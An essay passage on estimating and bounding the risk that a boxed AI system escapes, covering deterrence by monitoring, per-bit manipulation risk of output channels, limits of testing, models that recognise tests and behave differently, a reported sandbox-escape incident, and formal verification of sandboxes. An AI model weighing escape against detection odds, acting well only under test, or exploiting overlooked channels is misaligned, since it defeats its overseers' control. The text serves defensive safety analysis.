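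Terrorism analysts have long argued over how to model adversaries. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a formula that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. The formula multiplies the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do. One of Cox's objections was that it ignores correlations between these factors, which can reverse its ranking of targets.

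Multiplying the chance of a hole by the chance of an attack can rank two boxes in the wrong order. Suppose box A has a hole on 50% of days, and the system inside attacks on 50% of days. Box B has a hole on 60% of days, and the system inside attacks on 60% of days, whether or not there is a hole. If the system in A can tell when the hole is there and attacks only then, its attacks succeed on 50% of days, compared with 36% for B. Multiplying gives the correct 36% for B but only 25% for A, so it wrongly ranks B as the more dangerous box.

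Defenders of the conventional models replied that toy examples don't show that the critics' own methods would work on real terrorism problems. The critics answered that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. Both points seem right. The example shows that the formula can mislead, but a better model still needs a source of information about the adversary.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's preferred alternative, a two-level model. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence based on those predictions. The analysis produces the chance of an attack, whereas the older formula needs an expert to supply it at the start.

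The earlier condition for when an attempt is worthwhile can serve as the lower level of such a model. Suppose a system would gain 10 points by getting out, lose 90 if operators caught it failing, and lose nothing if it failed unnoticed. If it has a 5% chance of success and operators catch 1 failure in 1,000, its expected gain is 0.5 points and its expected loss is about 0.09, so it tries.

The developers can make only one improvement. A stronger wall that halves the chance of success to 2.5% still leaves an expected gain of 0.25 points, so the system tries and gets out 2.5% of the time. Better alarms that catch 1 in 100 failed attempts raise the expected loss to about 0.86 points, so the system doesn't try. A model with a fixed rate of attacks would rank the stronger wall higher, because it can't represent deterrence.

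The alarms deter the system here only because it loses so much if caught. If it lost 9 points instead of 90, its expected loss would return to about 0.09, it would still try to break out, and the stronger wall would have been the better choice. Developers using the two-level model therefore have to know the system's preferences, which they hoped the box would let them ignore. These preferences are harder to estimate than those of terrorists, who leave statements and a history of past attacks.

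### Pricing a channel

Some AI safety researchers have modelled boxing as a game between a research team and a powerful system whose aims the team cannot yet trust. The box is a set of failsafes, and the system escapes if it gets past all of them before the team notices. The team opens channels to study the system. Each channel provides information that may help the team improve the system's aims, but it also lets the system try to manipulate whoever reads the output. The game ends when the system escapes or the team releases it.

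Three things determine whether a channel is worth opening. The risk of escape rises with the system's capability and falls with the strength of the box, while the benefit depends on how efficiently the channel delivers useful information. Written as a formula, this gives

value of a channel = benefit − (bits × added escape risk per bit × cost of an escape)

An automated test that reports a percentage outputs about 7 bits, whereas a large file of the system's written answers might contain a million bits. Suppose, in invented units, that the test is worth 10, the answers are worth 50, and an escape would mean a loss of a million.

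For a weak system, each bit might add a risk of one in a trillion. Reading the answers then carries an expected loss of 1 unit and gains 50, so the team should read them. If a stronger system makes each bit 100 times riskier, the expected loss rises to 100 units and the team should stop. The percentage test is still worthwhile because its expected loss is less than a thousandth of a unit. If the team then builds a box that makes each bit ten times safer, the expected loss from reading the answers falls to 10 units and reading them is worthwhile again.

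The model therefore implies that testing should start with tests that reveal a lot in a few bits, and move to richer ones only after the system passes. More surprisingly, it also implies that once a system is capable enough, adding another researcher or another tool for inspecting its internal workings can do more harm than good, because each is another possible target for manipulation.

Counting bits is a crude way to measure that danger. The researchers who proposed the model accept that risk also depends on how quickly people have to judge what they read. The formula assumes that every bit adds the same risk, but an attempt to persuade someone might have almost no effect for fifty pages and then succeed on the next.

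The people who interact with the system may also deter it from attempting a breach, because they could raise the alarm. The formula counts lost benefit as the only downside of removing them. A team that closed most of its channels could reduce its exposure to manipulation while encouraging attempts by other routes. Which effect is larger depends on whether the system could more easily fool its observers or avoid them.

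The model is more convincing as a way to compare channels. If two tests are equally informative but only one lets the system write freely to a tired researcher, the other is probably the better choice, whatever the true risk per bit.

### Measurements and guesses

Putting these models to work on an AI box requires several kinds of input, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

| Input | Where it comes from |
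|---|---|
| Number of runs | Operators' records |
| Failure rates of ordinary hardware | Measurements on many similar parts |
| Human error rates | Published studies of comparable work |
| Share of failures with a common cause | Partly data for reactors, mostly a guess for AI boxes |
| List of possible routes | Expert judgement |
| Added escape risk per bit, and its growth with capability | A guess |
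| What the system would gain or lose by an attempt | A guess |

The share of failures with a common cause remains uncertain even in the nuclear industry, which has collected failure data for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that failure records for reactor parts usually show how a part failed, such as a pump that didn't start, but not always why, so one entry can combine several causes. The list of possible routes to a breach is also uncertain. The 2012 Kansas assessment gave no explanation of how its 142 events were chosen, beyond saying that experts were consulted, and the reviewers found that it had left out power failures and leaks outside the containment area.

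A developer who has to guess the breach rate should use a range, because a single middle value can greatly understate the risk. Suppose experts think a box is equally likely to have a breach rate of 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 1,000 per run. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of a breach is 0.1% in the first case and 63% in the second, for an average of about 32%. If the developer used only the midpoint of the two rates on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 32,000, the estimated chance would be about 3%.

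Another option is to do without an overall probability. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses a "weakest-link" rule, under which a claim that a system is safe to deploy can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. In this framework, inferring such a claim from a test relies on six assumptions. One is containment, and others include that the test covered enough situations and that its results carry over to real use. In one example, a complete record of the forces in a robot's grip can't support a claim about safe contact if the calibration file is missing.

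This rule suits an adversary that goes for the weakest point, and it prevents a developer from using strong evidence about the wall to make up for poor evidence about the people. But it gives only an upper limit on the chance that all six assumptions are true. If each had a 90% chance of being true, the rule would give 90%. The chance that all six were true would be 53% if they were independent, and could be as low as 40% if no two ever failed together.

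## How small a failure probability can evidence support?

A developer can try to measure a box's breach rate by running the system in the box many times and counting the breaches. With a decent box, the count will usually be zero. That doesn't show that the breach rate is zero, and the number of clean runs limits how low a rate the developer can claim.

### What a clean record shows

If the true breach rate is 1 in 1,000 per run and the runs are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean runs in a row is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that chance even smaller, so a developer who has seen 3,000 clean runs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Supporting the same limit with 99% confidence takes 4,602 clean runs, according to *Toward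 a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this box is good. One in 20 boxes with a breach rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass, so the probability that a box that passed is bad also depends on how common bad boxes are.

Showing that a breach rate is low takes a great deal of testing. In an earlier example, a box needed a breach rate of about 1 in a million per run to keep the chance of a breach over 10,000 runs to 1%. Supporting that rate takes 3 million tests without a breach, or 300 for every real run.

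The rule also assumes that the testers notice every breach. If their monitoring catches only half, 3,000 clean runs support a limit of 1 in 500. If it can't detect a certain kind of breach, the runs provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs. Patching a hole also changes the box, and the patch might contain a new mistake that the earlier runs can't rule out.

### Why testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met the strictest safety requirements. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That still allows about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

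They considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for T hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t), so it has only an even chance of lasting another T hours. A box that had held for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, would have roughly a 10% chance of holding for the following year.

This is pessimistic because real observers usually know more than that. But Littlewood and Strigini found that other kinds of evidence add less than people expect. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion of it should give the next attempt an 11 in 12 chance of success. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but that nobody had a way to validate ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

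In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Butler and Finelli noted an exception for slow systems that testers can speed up. If a system receives one input a month in real use and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years shrink to 16 days. A software sandbox is closer to this case than an aircraft is. A developer with 10,000 copies of a sandbox could complete 3 million one-hour runs in under two weeks, but tests of a sealed room with an operator inside can't be sped up this way.

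Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They argued that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and recognises every failure. After 3 million runs with no recorded breach, even a 1% chance that the monitoring can't detect the relevant kind of breach would matter far more than sampling error. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what testing can support depends on the system and the available evidence.

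### Tests that the system recognises

A badly wired box leaks whether or not the system inside knows it is being tested. But a system that can tell tests from real use might probe the box only in real use, so tests could miss the breaches that result from probing.

Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean runs, only the 300 it mistook for real use are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the runs are no evidence of whether it would probe the box in real use.

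Current models can recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each at random, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best. Because the researchers asked directly, the results don't show how often models consider whether something is a test unprompted, or act on the answer.

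*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, points out that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, so its silence is weak evidence that it is unaware. Testers may also be unable to disguise a containment test. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), many of the risks testers study arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. A sandbox with a tempting security hole could arouse the same suspicion.

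A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" of more than 1% between the settings. This is encouraging about most models, but a difference smaller than 1 in 100 can still be too large to support a claimed breach rate of 1 in 1,000. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no real consequences, in which case the test would overstate the risk.

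One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past conversations with OpenAI's models, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. The newer model showed about as much suspicion that it was being tested as models show in real use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates the researchers measured after release.

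The worst forecast for one model, GPT-5.4, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one kind of misbehaviour, when the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a developer could reduce with better engineering. The rarity of breaches is a harder problem, because the researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at least 3 times in 100,000, which is thirty times the one-in-a-million breach rate in the earlier example.

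### The cost of a little doubt

Bishop and colleagues worked out how much the doubt that remains after testing or expert review can matter. Their expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's chance of failing on any one occasion is at most y, and won't say anything more precise. In the worst case consistent with this, the chance is exactly y if the expert is right, and the system always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure is then

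(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident that a box's breach rate is at most 1 in 10,000 per run, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001. The result is 0.010099, or about 1%, a hundred times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the expert's doubt, because a 1% chance of certain failure outweighs a 99% chance of a tiny risk. A stronger wall that justified lowering y to one in a billion would still leave the result at about 1%, while evidence that halved the doubt would roughly halve the result.

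The 1% is for a single run, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using such a figure to calculate the risk over many runs. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of a breach is 9.5% if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong, which gives an overall chance of about 10.4%. Treating the 1% as an independent risk on every run would make a breach seem almost certain.

A few clean runs rule out the extreme assumption that a box always fails if the expert is wrong, and the worst-case failure probability improves quickly. In one of the paper's examples, the expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000. The worst case starts at about 1 in 95 and falls to about 1 in 1,750 after 50 clean trials. It never falls below 1 in 2,000, however long the clean record, unless the expert also gives some chance that the system has no faults.

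This improvement depends on the trials being representative. A system that behaved well in tests but attacked the box in real use would produce the same 50 clean runs. If the expert's 1% doubt comes from that possibility, the tests don't reduce it, and the worst case remains about 1%.

The designers of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain faced this kind of doubt in the early 1990s. They had required its protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure. They relaxed the requirement to 1 in 1,000 after a review of the whole plant found that this would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection and could support a stronger claim. Extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

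### When the analysis itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied similar reasoning to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

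P(not A) is the argument doubt, the chance that the analysis is wrong. In the example, it is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is wrong is also 1 in 1,000. The first term of the sum is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

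Bishop and colleagues' formula is the special case in which failure is certain if the claim is wrong. Ord and colleagues get a less extreme answer, but they need an extra estimate.

They base their figure for argument doubt on how often experts make mistakes. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a wrong dose can kill. These are loose comparisons, since a retracted biology paper has little in common with an engineering analysis that several teams have checked. Still, these error rates make it hard to believe that a long technical argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a serious mistake.

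Physicists have made such a mistake in a safety argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator, began operating, an influential analysis put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument, which relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, even though people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

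Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument, but its reassuring conclusion still held. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw therefore matters as much as the chance of a flaw.

### Claims that a breach is impossible

Some analyses conclude that a breach is physically impossible. P(X given A) is then zero, so the whole risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. If the chance that it is wrong and the chance of a breach in that case are again both 1 in 1,000, the probability of a breach is one in a million.

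Making the first figure smaller therefore achieves almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator, would cause a black-hole disaster. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind such a figure is flawed, it makes no practical difference whether the figure is 10^−40 or one in a billion.

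Ord and colleagues distinguish an argument's theory, model and calculations, since each can fail. For the sealed room, the theory is the physics of how information travels, and the model includes the list of channels. The model can be wrong even if the theory is sound. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Leaving a channel off the list would be a similar mistake.

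If the safety argument is flawed, failure could be much more likely for a box than for a collider because, unlike particles, a capable system with an incentive to probe might find the channel the argument missed. If it had a 1 in 10 chance of finding that channel, and the chance of a flaw in the argument was still 1 in 1,000, the risk of a breach would be 1 in 10,000.

### Does this make every small number worthless?

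Every argument has some chance of being wrong, but this doesn't rule out all claims of very low risk. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also cite Yudkowsky's observation that running a lottery requires predicting probabilities below one in a million. A lottery draw is simple, and its organisers can check their predictions against many results, whereas a new AI system in a new box is complex and has no such record.

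The method also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that the paper's reasoning is wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

If the estimated risk is already one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, but it could be far higher. Doubt about such an estimate is therefore mostly a reason to expect more risk. With less extreme estimates, doubt can often just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

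Developers can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument by adding a second one that doesn't share its weaknesses. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it made would decay immediately. In case that was wrong, they also argued that cosmic rays would have made similar black holes inside dense stars, and that if these were dangerous, they would have destroyed the stars long ago. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

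A shared weakness can remove much of this benefit, as it can with layers of containment. One team might calculate how much a sealed room could leak while another measures it with instruments. If both work from the same list of channels, one omission could invalidate both arguments. Asking the second team to write its own list might help more than giving it better instruments.

A record of how often similar analyses have failed would also help, by replacing the guess at argument doubt with a measurement. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties of software turn out to be false. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes an experiment to check whether confidence that a program has no faults predicts failure-free operation. AI developers could similarly publish a predicted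 breach rate for each box and later compare it with the breaches they find. They would need years to learn anything useful about very low rates this way, but they could discover overconfidence much sooner.

### Confidence in AI safety cases

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in the claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven components, all of which had to hold. To have 95% confidence in the claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, and the claim was only a small part of the full safety case.

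The arithmetic can penalise careful work, because stating an assumption that a less careful rival leaves unstated adds a component and lowers the argument's score. The arithmetic also applies only to components that must all hold. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also recommends combining alternative arguments so that the conclusion depends on fewer assumptions. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to justify, but thought that trying to produce them could improve a safety case.

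*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before an AI takes it, because tests that find no bad behaviour can't guarantee safety. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the evidence. If one member has the right theory, the true risk can't be higher than the most pessimistic member's estimate, so it is safe to act on that estimate. A weighted version gives less influence to implausible theories. The guarantee fails if no member has the right theory, which could happen for a box if every theory left out the same channel.

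Reviewers can look for such omissions directly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind assumed that an AI would need the stealth of a top human to do so. The reviewers pointed out that in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. That was an accident, but an AI that deliberately made a single harmful change might not need much stealth either. DeepMind could have run its stealth tests a million times without finding this problem, because the mistake was in assuming that stealth was necessary.

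## Can a box be proved sound?

Tests of a box cover only the runs that someone tried. Formal verification tries to cover every possible run by building a mathematical model of a component and proving, in steps a computer can check, that the model always has some property.

Suppose a boxed system may send out at most 100 characters, and a small program, the gate, enforces the limit. The gate keeps a count called *sent*, which starts at 0. When the system asks to send n characters, the gate works out *sent* + n. If the result is 100 or less, the gate releases the characters and stores the result as the new count. Otherwise it refuses and leaves the count alone. The property to prove is that *sent* never exceeds 100:

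1. At the start, *sent* is 0, so the property holds.
2. Suppose the property holds before a request. If the gate refuses, *sent* stays the same. If the gate agrees, the new count is a number that the gate has just found to be 100 or less. Either way, the property still holds afterwards.

These two steps cover any number of requests, of any size and in any order. Neither depends on what the system wants or how capable it is, so the proof holds even if the system can recognise tests and make their results misleading.

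The real gate may still leak even if the proof is correct, because the model may not match the machine. Numbers in the model have no upper limit, but a computer that stores the count in a single byte can represent only the numbers from 0 to 255, and larger totals start again from 0. If *sent* is 90 and the system asks to send 200 characters, the total is 290, which the computer stores as 34. The gate then releases all 200 characters.

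A proof can also establish the wrong property. A broken gate that releases everything and never updates its count keeps *sent* at 0, so it satisfies the property. The property should have restricted the characters that leave rather than the count. The blog microkerneldude shows how easy this mistake is to make, using the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. Requiring the output to be in order and the same length as the input isn't enough, because a program could ignore the numbers it was given and return 0, 1, 2 and so on. Also requiring every number in the output to appear in the input rules that out, but still allows 2, 2, 2 as the sorted version of 5, 2, 7.

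### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified component that could form part of a box is seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. Its developers have proved that the kernel's source code does exactly what its specification requires. For some processors, they have also proved that the kernel prevents one program from changing another's data, obtaining its secrets or interfering with its resources without authorisation.

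The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts the machine. This is unusually direct evidence that the proofs work and that the remaining faults are in the parts they don't cover. But a "defect" here means a departure from the specification, so a poor choice in the specification itself wouldn't count. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover.

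The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Several of them matter for an AI box.

| What the proofs assume | Why it matters for an AI box |
|---|---|
| The hardware works, and nobody has tampered with it | A technician could install a faulty chip |
| About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct | People have to review these lines by hand |
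| The machine has started up correctly, which takes about 1,200 lines of code | The proof begins only after start-up |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or well behaved | Graphics processors, which run most large models, are such devices |
| For secrecy, the hardware model includes every information channel | A program might signal through the timing of its work |

The developers acknowledge that the last assumption is false. Their secrecy proof covers the kernel's storage channels but not its timing channels, so it does not rule out a program signalling by varying the computer's load, as in Lampson's example.

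The proofs also depend on how operators set up the system. They show that one program can't alter another's data unless someone has given it permission. If an administrator grants that permission by mistake, the kernel will allow the change without violating the proof. Some versions include a verified program that sets up the machine to match a written description, but someone still has to write that description correctly.

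More work can shorten the list of assumptions. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, was correct. Later proofs about those instructions made this assumption unnecessary on some machines. Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs, completed the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. It also made one of the proof's conditions easier to meet. Developers used to have to set a single schedule when they built the kernel, which fixed how much time each group of programs would get for as long as the system ran. Operators can now switch between several schedules, for example using one during start-up and another afterwards.

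Verified isolation has also reached commercial cloud computing. A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines (simulated computers) on one physical machine, and software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's Graviton5 machines are the first in a major public cloud to have formally verified isolation between virtual machines. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that the proof covers the secrecy and integrity of each virtual machine's data, and it treats verification as a complement to testing. PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* explains that the secrecy result is relative to a definition of who is watching and which flows of information are allowed. A developer who runs an AI system on such a machine has strong evidence about its isolation from neighbouring virtual machines, but that evidence doesn't help if the developer has also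 given the system an internet connection.

### Proving something about the agent's software

AI agents usually act through a framework, which is ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions. Moon and Varshney verify this framework rather than the model. They treat each action as one item from a fixed list, such as reading a particular file or calling a particular tool. The framework must convert the model's output into an item on the list before acting on it.

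The proof allows the AI to choose any item at any time, as the proof about the gate allowed requests of any size. Moon and Varshney first define a simple abstract machine and prove that it satisfies a safety policy whatever actions it receives. They then prove that every step of a more detailed model of the framework corresponds to a permitted step of the abstract machine, so no sequence of actions, however long or carefully chosen, can make the detailed model produce a forbidden effect. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks the proofs.

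They applied this method to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, with a menu of four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny then translated the verified version into a working Python program. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the program recorded only the permitted ones.

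How much this guarantees depends on the menu of approved tools. If one of them lets the agent run any command, the proof provides almost no protection, as Moon and Varshney acknowledge. The proof also doesn't cover whether what the agent says is true or manipulative. If an approved tool lets it message Alice, the operator in the earlier example, the agent can still persuade her to do something harmful.

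The guarantee also covers only the framework, not faults in the Python runtime, the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware. The proof's model of the framework leaves out timing and simultaneous operations, and the proof doesn't cover the code that turns the AI model's raw output into menu items. If the agent can reach a file or a network without going through the menu, the theorem doesn't apply to what it does there.

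Moon and Varshney argue that their approach has an advantage over methods that depend on the model's good behaviour, because the match between a specification and a running program doesn't get worse as models become more capable. This is true of the match itself, but a more capable model is more likely to find a mismatch that already exists. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some route bypasses the menu. If a weak model has a 1% chance of finding the route if it exists, the chance of a breach is 1 in 10,000. If a strong model has a 50% chance, it is 1 in 200 with the same software and proof.

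### When a language model writes the specification

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, and the Dafny verifier checked each part in under three seconds. This makes verification much less work, but a model that can see the code might write a property that just describes what the code does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the property. They also required Dafny to reject a version of the proof with its main content removed and another with a deliberate mistake.

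To test the effect of hiding the code, they repeated the process with the code visible. One of their test agents looked up documents, but the template for the safety property had places only for things like file reads and tool calls. The language model detected this mismatch in the code and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was then true because there were no recorded calls. This specification passed every check but left the document lookups unmonitored, much like the broken gate that never updated its count.

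When the code was hidden, the model recorded the lookups as if they were tool calls, so the rule did restrict them. Moon and Varshney conclude that their checks are necessary but not sufficient, and propose another check that would catch rules that apply to nothing. A person reading the specification could also check whether each rule would ever forbid anything.

Some decisions aren't suitable for a proof. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes machine-checked proofs that a skill, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities, stays within the permissions it declares. People would still have to decide whether a skill with those permissions should exist.

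### Checking the sandbox with a solver

Most sandboxes have no proof like seL4's. Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, proposes checking their code for certain errors before putting a powerful model inside. The proposal followed an incident in April 2026, when an Anthropic model told to try to escape a sandbox succeeded and then took further actions nobody had asked for.

Blain's tool looks for a family of arithmetic errors in programs written in C and C++, which are common in low-level software. It translates a suspect calculation into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver either finds an input that triggers the error or proves that no input within the stated limits can do so.

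For the gate that stores its count in one byte, the solver looks for a request that passes the check even though the true total is over 100. It could find the earlier case, a count of 90 and a request for 200 characters. If the programmer then makes the gate refuse any single request above 100, the total can be at most 200, which fits in a byte, so the solver would find no such case.

This is much less work than verifying a whole kernel, but ruling out one kind of error in one calculation doesn't show that a sandbox isolates what is inside it. Blain demonstrated the tool on four open-source projects, none of them an AI sandbox, using formulas that represent simplified extracts of their code. The proposal also includes three other layers, which would check an agent's actions before they happen, control what it sends out and monitor it as it runs. These exist as working software, but Blain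 had not finished testing them together for containment. Anthropic has not published the flaw that its model used, so nobody outside the company can say whether the solver would have found it.

### The weakest piece of evidence

A developer might combine a verified framework with a solver-checked sandbox and an ordinary review of the network settings. Under the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues, reviewers could grade each necessary kind of evidence as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong and cap the claim at the lowest grade.

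In one of the paper's examples, an agent does well at tasks using simulated websites and tools, and its developer claims that it would be safe to let the agent use people's real accounts. The test records are complete and other people can repeat the tests, so both of those grades are Strong. But there is no evidence that the permission controls would contain an agent with access to real accounts, so containment is graded Absent, as is the whole claim. Running ten times as many simulated tasks wouldn't change this. The developer could still make the narrower claim that the agent completes its tasks with the access it has in the sandbox.

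The rule works the same way when some of the evidence is a proof. Suppose a developer claims that an agent can't change anything outside its workspace during a run, and a reviewer gives these invented grades:

| What the claim needs | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The framework allows only permitted actions | Machine-checked proof | Strong |
| The sandbox limits anything that bypasses the framework | Solver checks and attack tests | Moderate |
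| The agent has no other route to the network | One review of the settings, six months ago | Weak |

The claim as a whole is rated Weak. Extending the proof wouldn't raise that rating, but checking the settings before every run might. A proof alone also wouldn't earn this framework's top grade for containment, which requires a tested boundary and a tested way to intervene.

The result depends on the reviewer's list of what the claim needs. If the reviewer forgot to list the network settings, the claim's rating would rise from Weak to Moderate without any new evidence.

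### Does computability theory rule out a secure box?

Some writers argue that proving a box secure is impossible in principle. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and co-authors used the halting problem to argue that total containment is impossible. The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

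Suppose someone had a procedure, Harm, that could examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would hurt people. Take any program T whose halting is in question, and build a new program that does two things:

1. It runs a harmless simulation of T.
2. If the simulation stops, it does something harmful.

The new program causes harm if T stops, and otherwise never gets to the second step. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

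The proof is correct, but it only rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. Someone may still be able to answer the question for a particular program. The same reasoning shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print the letter "a", yet a program that prints "hello" and stops clearly never will.

A box also doesn't have to predict whether the program inside it is harmful. Alfonseca and co-authors assume that strict containment would require simulating the program, but the gate enforces its limit by refusing requests, without any information about the program that makes them. Its proof covers every program, including those for which nobody can determine whether they halt. A checker can likewise avoid the theorem by rejecting every program it can't show to be safe, though it will then sometimes reject harmless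 ones.

Time limits help too. We can always decide whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Each episode in BoMAI's room has such a limit, but checking every possible episode in advance would be far too slow.

The theorem matters more for checking what the operators let out than for the box itself. Suppose a boxed system writes software, and the operators want a filter that releases every harmless program and stops every harmful one. No filter can do this for all programs. The operators have to accept mistakes, restrict the kinds of program they will release, or require the system to supply a proof that each one is harmless. This doesn't show that the box itself is flawed, and a developer who never releases unchecked programs avoids most of the problem.

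### What a proof leaves in doubt

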